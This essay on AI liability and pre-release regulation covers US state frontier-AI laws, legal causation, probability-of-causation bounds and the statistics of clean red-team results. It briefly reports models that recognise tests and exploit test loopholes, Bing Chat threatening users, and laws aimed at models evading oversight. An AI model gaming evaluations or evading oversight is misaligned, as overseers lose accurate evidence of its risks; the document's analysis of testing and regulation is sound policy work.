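# Predicting AI Harm Before Deployment and Attributing It Afterwards

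## Two demands on evidence: a forecast before release and a cause after harm

Before an AI system is released, the law can require its developer to find out what could go wrong and reduce the risk. This requires a forecast of how the system will behave. After an injury, a court can make the developer pay, but it needs a finding that the system caused that particular injury. Neither the forecast nor the finding is easy to get for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, because its behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text and no engineer wrote down the rules it follows.

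Suppose a seventy-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what would help his sore knee. He mentioned the warfarin nine messages earlier, but the chatbot suggests ibuprofen twice a day. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of internal bleeding, and three weeks later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer.

Six months earlier, a reviewer had to decide whether that model was fit for release. She needed to estimate how often it would give advice this dangerous across millions of health questions, and how much damage would follow. If the man sues, the court must decide whether the chatbot's answer caused his bleeding, and it has only his ulcer and one conversation to examine, if anyone kept the conversation. He had ibuprofen in his bathroom cabinet and might have taken it anyway, and some people on warfarin bleed without taking any. If the reviewer had learned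 that the model gives such advice once in fifty thousand health conversations, she would have had most of what she needed, but that rate would help the court very little in deciding what caused this man's bleeding.

### The terms

An ex-ante regime requires a developer to assess or reduce risk before it releases a model. The legal scholar Weil (2025) explains in *The case for AI liability* that "ex ante" means "before the fact". Ex-post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened and someone has proved it.

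The reviewer has two main kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when pushed to do its best. She could ask outright whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and a good model would probably get that right. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to choose. Propensity matters more for this patient, because he is now talking about his knee and the model would have to bring up the warfarin unprompted. Capability matters more for deliberate misuse, such as getting help with making a pathogen, because the user will push the model. A developer can gather such results into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence given for each step so that critics can challenge the weak ones.

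Lawyers start from the but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. In a negligence case, they compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. So the man's lawyer has to show that some reasonable safeguard, perhaps a check for drug interactions, would have changed the chatbot's answer, and that a different answer would have changed what he swallowed. It isn't enough to show that he would be well if he had never opened the chatbot.

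Courts also separate general causation, whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether the exposure caused this person's harm. Pharmacologists have long known that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause bleeding, so the dispute in this case would be over specific causation. If a family claimed that months of conversation with a chatbot had caused a psychosis, general causation would be disputed too.

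### Laws that run on forecasts

California was the first American state to legislate for the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and check whether a model has reached them. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

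This is mostly capability evidence. Propensity evidence has a small role, chiefly where the framework must address the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. The statute sets no pass mark, so a developer that tests weakly, finds nothing and honestly reports that has complied, provided it followed its own framework.

SB 53 does not cover the case of the man with the ulcer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Bad medical advice does not meet this second condition, no matter how many people receive it.

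New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and calls for nearly the same documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers have been able to register since November 10, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Although the act is a disclosure law, one clause in the bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), concerns causation. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

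Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit concerns compliance with the Act's framework requirements, and that the auditor reports on material deviations, internal controls and the audit's own methods. A company could therefore pass the audit even if its tests don't predict harm.

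In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The Act as passed also gave the European Commission the power to fine these providers from August 2, 2026. The evidence is again mainly a forecast, but providers must reduce the risks as well as describe them.

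None of the three American state laws lets an official stop a release because of a forecast of harm. A federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated in Congress would create a limited power to do so. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

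That burden of proof would be very hard to meet with the evidence developers now produce. A capability evaluation can show that a model can help with a pathogen, but whether the danger is imminent depends on who will use the model and when, which no test of the model measures. So if the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can release the model. Drug approval works the other way, keeping a product off the market until a regulator approves it. Much of the dispute over ex-ante rules is about which side should bear the burden of proof.

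### Laws that run on proof of cause

The law that is useful to the man with the ulcer is much older. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already applies to AI developers. Under negligence law, a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and it must pay damages if its failure to take that care causes physical harm or property damage. Product liability law varies by state and can be stricter, giving less weight to how careful the maker was.

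Courts have mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object, which made it doubtful that a chatbot would count as one. This has been changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software.

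Weil thinks AI governance should rely mainly on liability, because it works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A legislature that writes safety rules has to settle on some view of the risk beforehand, whereas a court waits for an injury and makes the developer pay more when the injuries are greater. This is a good argument, but it assumes that injured people can prove what injured them, and a developer pays nothing for harm that nobody can trace. van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. They add that damages cannot exceed what a company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives too weak a reason to guard against the largest disasters. If they had to choose between regulation and tort law, they would probably choose regulation.

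SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would remove part of the burden. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Weil argues that under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, they would instead have to show that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. They would still have to trace the emails to the model.

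### How the two regimes mix

No country relies on one regime alone, and evidence produced for one is also used in the other. California's and New York's laws both leave existing legal remedies in place. But New York's and Illinois's laws expressly create no new right for private people to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalties. An injured person therefore has to use the disclosure laws indirectly. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's legislature wrote SB 53 with catastrophes in mind, so a developer's breach of it could help the victims of a cyberattack but would do little for a man with an ulcer.

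The paperwork may help his case more than the breach does. If the reviewer's file shows that the model missed drug interactions in testing and the company released it anyway, the company will struggle to call his injury unforeseeable. Companies know this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case that a company lost partly because of its internal communications about risk. Liability alone can therefore discourage a developer from producing the evidence a court would need. A legal duty to test and record the results counteracts that incentive.

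### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that any "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more basic objection that a probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate it against.

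The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Casper and colleagues reply that a legislature that waits for strong evidence will tend to neglect risks that are hidden, hard to measure or new, because the existing evidence is a skewed sample of the evidence there could be. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others have no precedent, and a run of good results before a first disaster can mislead, as nine successful launches did before the Challenger explosion in 1986.

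They also place a line from the Lofgren letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the three are hard to tell apart. This comparison is the weaker part of their case because it uses only examples in which the warnings turned out to be right, and someone could also compile a list of false alarms.

Their more useful contribution is a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. They concede that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February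 2025 and the United States had one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) extends the same logic, arguing that requiring companies to analyse and report would make sense even if today's safety tests were worthless.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group reserved its high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, and a duty to publish test results commits a government to very little. The American states have since taken roughly this course, adopting process rules instead of SB 1047's ban. The camps still disagree over rules that would stop a release, but some developers have themselves taken precautions without waiting for proof of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several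 companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A required test that misses a danger can reassure people who ought to worry, so Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat the downside of process rules as little more than extra paperwork. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

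## Theory: why forecasting an effect and finding a cause are different inferences

Better testing would help the reviewer, but a court could not tell from statistics about a model, even perfect ones, whether the model caused one man's ulcer. Statisticians use the term "effects of causes" for the study of what will follow if somebody takes an action, such as releasing a model. They use "causes of effects" for the study of whether a particular earlier event brought about something that has already happened. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014), in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, point out that much of science deals with the effects of causes, and argue that the causes of effects need their own framing and possibly different data. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, trace the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that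 the effects of causes are much easier to study.

Their standard example is Ann, who has a headache. In a large randomised trial, 30% of the people who took aspirin recovered, against 12% of those who didn't. If Ann is like the people in the trial, these two numbers are all she needs to decide whether to take aspirin. Now suppose she took it and recovered. She has nothing left to predict, but to tell whether the aspirin cured her, she would need to know whether the headache would have gone away without it, and she can never find that out.

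The trial narrows the chance that aspirin caused Ann's recovery to between 60% and 100%. Of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, the other 18 owe their recovery to aspirin, and the chance that Ann is one of them is 18 in 30, or 60%. But the 12 might be different people, whose recovery aspirin would prevent. Then all 30 owe their recovery to aspirin, and the chance is 100%. No trial, however large, can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can be observed both with and without aspirin.

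### The two quantities

Let p1 be the chance that a user comes to harm if the developer releases the model, and p0 the chance that the same kind of person comes to harm if it does not. For N users, the expected change in harm is

N × (p1 − p0)

The court needs the probability of causation, PC, which is the chance that someone who used the model and came to harm would have escaped the harm without it. Write Y1 = 1 if a person would come to harm with the model and Y1 = 0 if not, and define Y0 in the same way for that person without the model. Then

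PC = P(Y0 = 0, given that the person used the model and Y1 = 1)

Y0 and Y1 belong to the same person, so nobody ever observes both. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can still pin the answer down. If RR is the relative risk, p1 divided by p0, then

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

These bounds assume no confounding, meaning that users and non-users would have had the same rate of harm if neither group had used the model. Lonely people, for example, may be more likely both to use chatbots and to become ill, which would make a simple comparison of users with non-users misleading. Without confounding, the bounds are as tight as the two rates allow. Getting a single number also requires assuming "no prevention", meaning that using the model never prevents the harm. Under both assumptions, PC equals 1 − 1/RR.

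This is the basis for a common legal rule of thumb. The claimant in a civil case usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, and a relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50%. One example is benfluorex, a drug that French doctors prescribed for diabetes and often for weight loss until researchers linked it to heart valve disease. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those who took it were 3.1 times as likely to be hospitalized with the disease. If the researchers had removed all the confounding (their adjustments were fairly crude), the probability that the drug caused the disease in a hospitalized patient who took it would be at least 68%. By September 2014 the manufacturer had agreed to compensate more than 350 people.

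### A rare harm and a common one

Two invented cases show how much the forecast and the finding can differ. In one, a model raises the risk of a rare injury from 2 to 5 per 10,000 users. In the other, it raises the risk of a common problem, such as a spell of poor sleep, from 20% to 30%. The probabilities of causation below assume that there is no confounding and that the model never prevents either harm.

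| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of causation | 60% | 33% |
| People who come to harm, per million users | 500 | 300,000 |
| Extra harms, per million users | 300 | 100,000 |

If these statistics are the only evidence, each of the 500 people with the rare injury can show that the model more likely than not caused it. The developer then pays for all 500 injuries, although the model caused only 300. None of the 300,000 people with the common problem can show this, so the developer pays nothing for the 100,000 cases the model caused.

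Before release, the common harm is the easier one to detect. A trial that gave the model to 1,000 people and withheld it from another 1,000 would easily detect a rise in the common harm from 20% to 30%, but would probably see no case of the rare injury among the people using the model. Liability can catch the rare injury but misses the common harm, so combining it with a rule that relies on forecasts can catch both.

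### Why the no-prevention assumption matters

The conclusion that nobody with the common problem can win depends on the assumption that the model never protects anyone. Without that assumption, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Suppose the model protects 60,000 of the 200,000 people per million who would otherwise have had the problem. Since 300,000 people have the problem, the model must have caused it in 160,000 who would otherwise have been fine. The probability that it caused a given sufferer's problem is then 160,000 out of 300,000, or 53%.

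Chatbots plausibly protect some people. The same model that overlooked that one man was taking warfarin may have warned another patient against ibuprofen he was about to take. If the relative risk stays the same, a developer that cites the people its model has saved in its defense strengthens each injured user's argument that the model caused the injury.

But a claimant can't prove such an argument from the two rates alone. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains that data can sometimes show that the no-prevention assumption is false but can't confirm it, because it concerns what would happen to the same person both with and without the exposure. A relative risk below 2 therefore leaves open whether the exposure probably caused the harm, and the claimant, who has the burden of proof, loses. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the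 balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability of causation between 0.4 and 0.8.

### What would narrow the range

Facts about the person help most. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which the overall relative risk is exactly 2, so the probability of causation is at least 50%. The population consists of two equal groups. The exposure raises the rate of the outcome from 12% to 60% in the first group and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the second. The minimum probability of causation is therefore 80% for someone in the first group and zero for someone in the second. Even if the court can't tell which group the person belongs to, knowing that the groups exist raises the minimum to 67%. For the man with the ulcer, useful facts would include his age, his dose of warfarin and any earlier bleeding.

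Dawid and colleagues consider an exposure that acts entirely through one intermediate step. Researchers have measured that step, but the court doesn't know whether it occurred in this person. In such cases, knowing how the exposure works can lower the top of the range for the probability of causation but never changes the bottom, so it can only help the defendant. In their example, the top falls from 100% to 76% and the bottom stays at 60%. With a chatbot, the obvious intermediate step is what it told the user, which is one reason the conversation log matters so much.

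Combining trial data with records of what people chose for themselves can greatly change the estimated probability of causation. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a Mr A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the simple formula gives a probability of causation of 12.5%. Outside the trial, half the patients chose the drug and 2 in 1,000 of them died, while 28 in 1,000 of those who declined it died. The deaths among the decliners amount to 14 in 1,000 of all patients, the same as the trial's death rate without the drug. The decliners therefore account for all the deaths that would have happened without the drug. None of the people who chose it would have died otherwise, so the drug killed Mr A.

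Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers, and any realistic sampling error would remove the certainty. But their point still applies to AI, because people who seek out a companion chatbot may differ from volunteers assigned to use one, and a court that sees only the experimental data could be badly wrong about the people who sought it out. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the same kind of bounds to harms that come in degrees, where the dispute may be over whether the person would otherwise have been less badly hurt.

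### Without the model, compared with what?

All of this assumes agreement on what "without the model" means. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a case in which more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court found that the women had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, though it was prepared to consider it for 80. It then found no proof of specific causation in either of the two cases selected for closer attention. A woman on 80 milligrams could compare her health with what it would have been on no drug, on 40 milligrams, or after two years of treatment instead of three, and each comparison is a separate question that may have a different answer.

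A chatbot's effect can be compared with at least as many alternatives. Without it, the man might have searched the web, used a rival chatbot or rung a pharmacist. In a negligence case, the comparison is with the same chatbot plus a reasonable safeguard. The reviewer also needs a comparison for her forecast, but she can use several. A court has to settle on one, and the choice is partly a matter of policy. When American states sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers save the health service money by dying early. Dawid and colleagues report that courts have usually refused to hear this defence, and instead compare what happened with a world in which people lived just as long but in better health.

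### When to prefer liability and when to prefer regulation

Proof of cause also matters to people who never go to court, because the prospect of paying for harm is supposed to make developers careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation does more to encourage care: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, how likely the firm is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

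Firms usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regulator that can't tell one firm's risk from another's and so sets a single standard to suit the average. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little, whereas a firm that expects to pay for its own accidents will match its spending to its risk. AI developers likewise know far more about their models than any agency does. But the paper also considers a regulator that knows something the firms don't, in which case regulation can correct firms that underestimate the danger. A government with secret intelligence about who is trying to build biological weapons could be in that position.

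The case for regulation is stronger when a firm could cause more harm than its assets could pay for. This is a practical concern as well as a hypothetical one. Character.AI, the chatbot company behind the *Garcia* case, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The case for regulation is also stronger when a firm might escape suit, which Shavell says can happen because the harm is hard to trace to its source or because it is spread thinly over many people. The common harm in the table has both features.

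It is harder to say whether litigation or regulation costs less to run. Courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to supervise every firm, including those that would never have hurt anyone. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so supervising them is cheap. Litigation is also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment and that most viable claims settle first, so courts may take a long time to work out what the law requires of developers.

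Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical tort but that major hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation. By his criteria, the largest AI risks also need direct regulation. The man's ulcer case looks more like a typical tort, though it is unusually hard to prove.

### How weak attribution dilutes deterrence

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm by two percentage points. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to take it. A developer that always had to pay for the harm would take it, because doing so would save $20 million in expected damages. But if victims sue and prove their case only 30% of the time, the precaution saves the developer just $6 million in expected damages (0.02 × 0.3 × $1 billion), so a developer that cares only about money will skip it. The developer recovers the cost of the precaution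 only if victims succeed at least half the time.

Shavell writes the general version as a firm that chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q the chance of a suit, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × h. In Shavell's model every suit succeeds, so for AI it makes sense to let q include the chance that the victim proves causation. Having too few assets has the same effect as a low q. A developer with only $300 million would also save just $6 million from the precaution, even if every victim won. Once the possible harm exceeds what the firm owns, making the harm still larger gives it no further reason to be careful.

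Combining regulation and liability generally does best in Shavell's model. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if q or y is low enough, no firm exceeds the minimum and liability adds nothing. For the common harm in the table, q is zero, so preventing it depends entirely on the forecast.

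Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, Weil expects courts to check only whether a company used well-established safety techniques, just as they check whether a driver was drunk or texting but not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a heavy car. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, supports part of this argument. In his simplest model, a firm takes the right amount of care under either rule. But under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. For an AI developer, that could mean releasing a model too widely. Strict liability fixes this, but victims still have to prove what caused their injury. If 70% of claims fail because victims can't prove causation, the developer in the example will still skip the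 precaution.

### Paying more when caught

The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q. If victims succeed 30% of the time, the court awards $3.33 billion for a $1 billion harm, and the precaution is again worth $20 million to the developer. But q is hard to estimate, because a court sees only the claims that people bring and has no count of the victims who never learned that AI was involved. If it estimated the success rate at 70% when the true rate was 30%, it would award only $1.43 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $8.6 million, which is still too little.

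Multiplied damages also work only if the developer has $3.33 billion, and they multiply the court's mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make litigation unpredictable, which deters useful activity as well as harmful activity. They propose that regulators set safety standards in advance and that, in some situations, firms that comply be immune from suit. Their worry about court errors is reasonable for AI, where a court could easily mistake a coincidence for a cause. But immunity would be a mistake if the standard only required tests that don't predict harm.

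No multiplier helps when q is zero. For the common harm, a court could instead award each of the 300,000 sufferers a third of their losses, and the developer would then pay the right total. But some of that money would go to 200,000 people whom the model never hurt, and a third is the right fraction only if the model protects nobody from the harm.

*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) considers using a tax to make up for suits that nobody brings. In the running example, a developer that skipped the precaution would owe the state $14 million on top of the $6 million in expected damages. The tax works even if no victim can prove anything. But the state would have to estimate the expected harm in advance, and one of liability's main advantages is that it doesn't require this estimate.

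### Weil's damages for near misses

In a longer article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a more ambitious remedy for harms too large for any company to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases when the failure shows that the developer also risked causing a catastrophe. Most American courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

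Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $100 million. A developer worth $50 billion could lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. If releases like this one lead on average to ten successful lawsuits over smaller failures of the same kind, an extra $9.5 million in damages in each would cover the remaining $95 million. The developer would pay these damages before any catastrophe, while it was still solvent and courts could still enforce payment.

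The proposal addresses the ability to pay better than any available alternative, but the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right addition would be about $95,000 per case, but a trial record is unlikely to establish which estimate is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of catastrophe applies fully here. It also undercuts Weil's main argument for liability, because the court would still have to settle a dispute about risk.

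A developer could also prevent the small failures without reducing the large risk, for example by training its model to avoid petty fraud while doing nothing about its ability to attack a power grid. And some catastrophes may happen without a smaller failure first. Penalizing near misses is still worth adding to regulation, since even a rough penalty would be closer to the true cost than none.

### Compulsory insurance

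A law could instead require developers to insure themselves up to some large sum. A company with only $100 million would lose at most that amount if it caused a $1 billion harm, so the precaution is worth only $2 million to it. If the company must carry $1 billion of cover, and the insurer can see whether it has taken the precaution, taking it should lower the premium by about $20 million. The company will then spend the $10 million on the precaution.

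Insurance can pay damages that the company can't afford, though no insurer would cover a trillion-dollar loss. But victims still have to prove their case, and the insurer pays only when they win. If they win 30% of the time, the precaution cuts the premium by only $6 million, and the company again skips it. If the insurer can't see whether the company takes the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

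Insurers would have a financial reason to find out how dangerous a model is. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but a new model has no past claims. To decide whether a precaution cuts the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, an insurer would have to rely on tests of the model before its release.

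## Theory: how much a clean test result can prove about rare harm

An insurer pricing coverage for a new model will often see a test with no failures, and how reassuring that is depends on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after a test with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

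Suppose the reviewer runs 100,000 simulated health conversations and the model never gives dangerous advice. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, so a billion real conversations could still contain as many as 30,000 failures. There may be far fewer, but her test can't show that. If the true rate were one in 50,000, she would still see no failures about one time in seven. To lower the upper bound to one in a billion, she would need three billion simulated conversations without a failure.

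Independence is a strong assumption, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a set of prompts provides only as much evidence as an independent set about 29% of its size. The reviewer's upper bound would then be roughly 100,000 failures per billion conversations. Independence also fails if the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout.

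### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model has an unacceptable harm rate, pu, or that it has a lower, acceptable rate, ps. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the risky model divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − pu) / (1 − ps)]^n

The new odds that the model is risky are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

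If the risky rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is 0.5% and the test has 458 prompts, the risky model would pass 1% of the time and the acceptable one 10% of the time, so Λ is 0.1. After a clean result, a reviewer who started at even odds would think there was a 9% chance that the model was risky. If the risky rate is instead 0.1%, the acceptable rate is 0.05% and the test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, the risky model would pass 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time. Λ is then 0.77, and the reviewer's estimate would fall only from 50% to 44%, so the clean result is almost no evidence.

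The table extends this to rarer harms. In each row, the acceptable rate is half the risky one.

| Risky model's harm rate | Chance it passes 520 prompts | Λ for a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

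For small rates, the natural logarithm of Λ is close to −n × (pu − ps), which is minus the difference between the numbers of failures expected under the two hypotheses. If a developer can run at most 100,000 trials and ps is half of pu, a clean result can halve the odds only if 100,000 × pu/2 is at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. So pu has to be at least 1.4 in 100,000. Even if the acceptable model never failed, this threshold would drop only to 0.7 in 100,000.

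Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given budget. Reanalysing the same results can't raise this ceiling. A stricter scorer that also counts borderline answers can raise it, but only because it counts a more common event.

The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If the regulator thinks it is 100 times as bad, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, Λ must be 0.01 or lower. Reaching that takes 915 clean prompts if the risky rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

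Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms and that nobody should expect larger ones to prove that very rare harms are absent. The second conclusion is right, but the first is a little generous. A clean run on 458 prompts is strong evidence partly because even the acceptable model would produce at least one harmful answer in 90% of such runs. A developer whose model is acceptable will therefore usually have a few failures to explain and will need to interpret the count.

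### Why a discriminating test beats a larger one

In an adaptive test, an expert attacks the model, studies its answers and changes approach. Let q1 be the chance that such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the chance against an acceptable one. These replace the two harm rates in the formula for Λ. If q1 is 90% and q0 is 10%, a single unsuccessful campaign gives a Λ of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much.

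Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a method's success rate against unsafe models is uninformative without its success rate against acceptable ones. If a method breaks 90% of both, its failure against a new model is no evidence of safety. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five unsuccessful campaigns reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by less than one unsuccessful campaign with the better method.

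Measuring q1 requires a reference model that the developer knows to be unsafe. Measuring q0 is harder because someone must first show that a model is acceptable. Each trial must also be a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial. An adaptive campaign tests whether a skilled attacker can get a behaviour out of the model. That matters when the concern is help with weapons, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get bad advice.

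### What one failure proves

If a tester gets a dangerous answer and can reproduce it, the model is capable of giving that answer. The main remaining doubt is whether the tester or the scoring program has mistaken a harmless reply for a dangerous one. No number of clean trials could prove that the model is incapable of giving a dangerous answer. A reproduced failure would therefore help the man with the ulcer rebut any claim by the developer that its chatbot could never recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin.

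One failure in 520 independent prompts does not establish the failure rate, because it is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. Even that range is unjustified if the tester went looking for the failure, because the prompts were then not a random sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The search finds where and how the model fails but does not estimate how likely those failures are.

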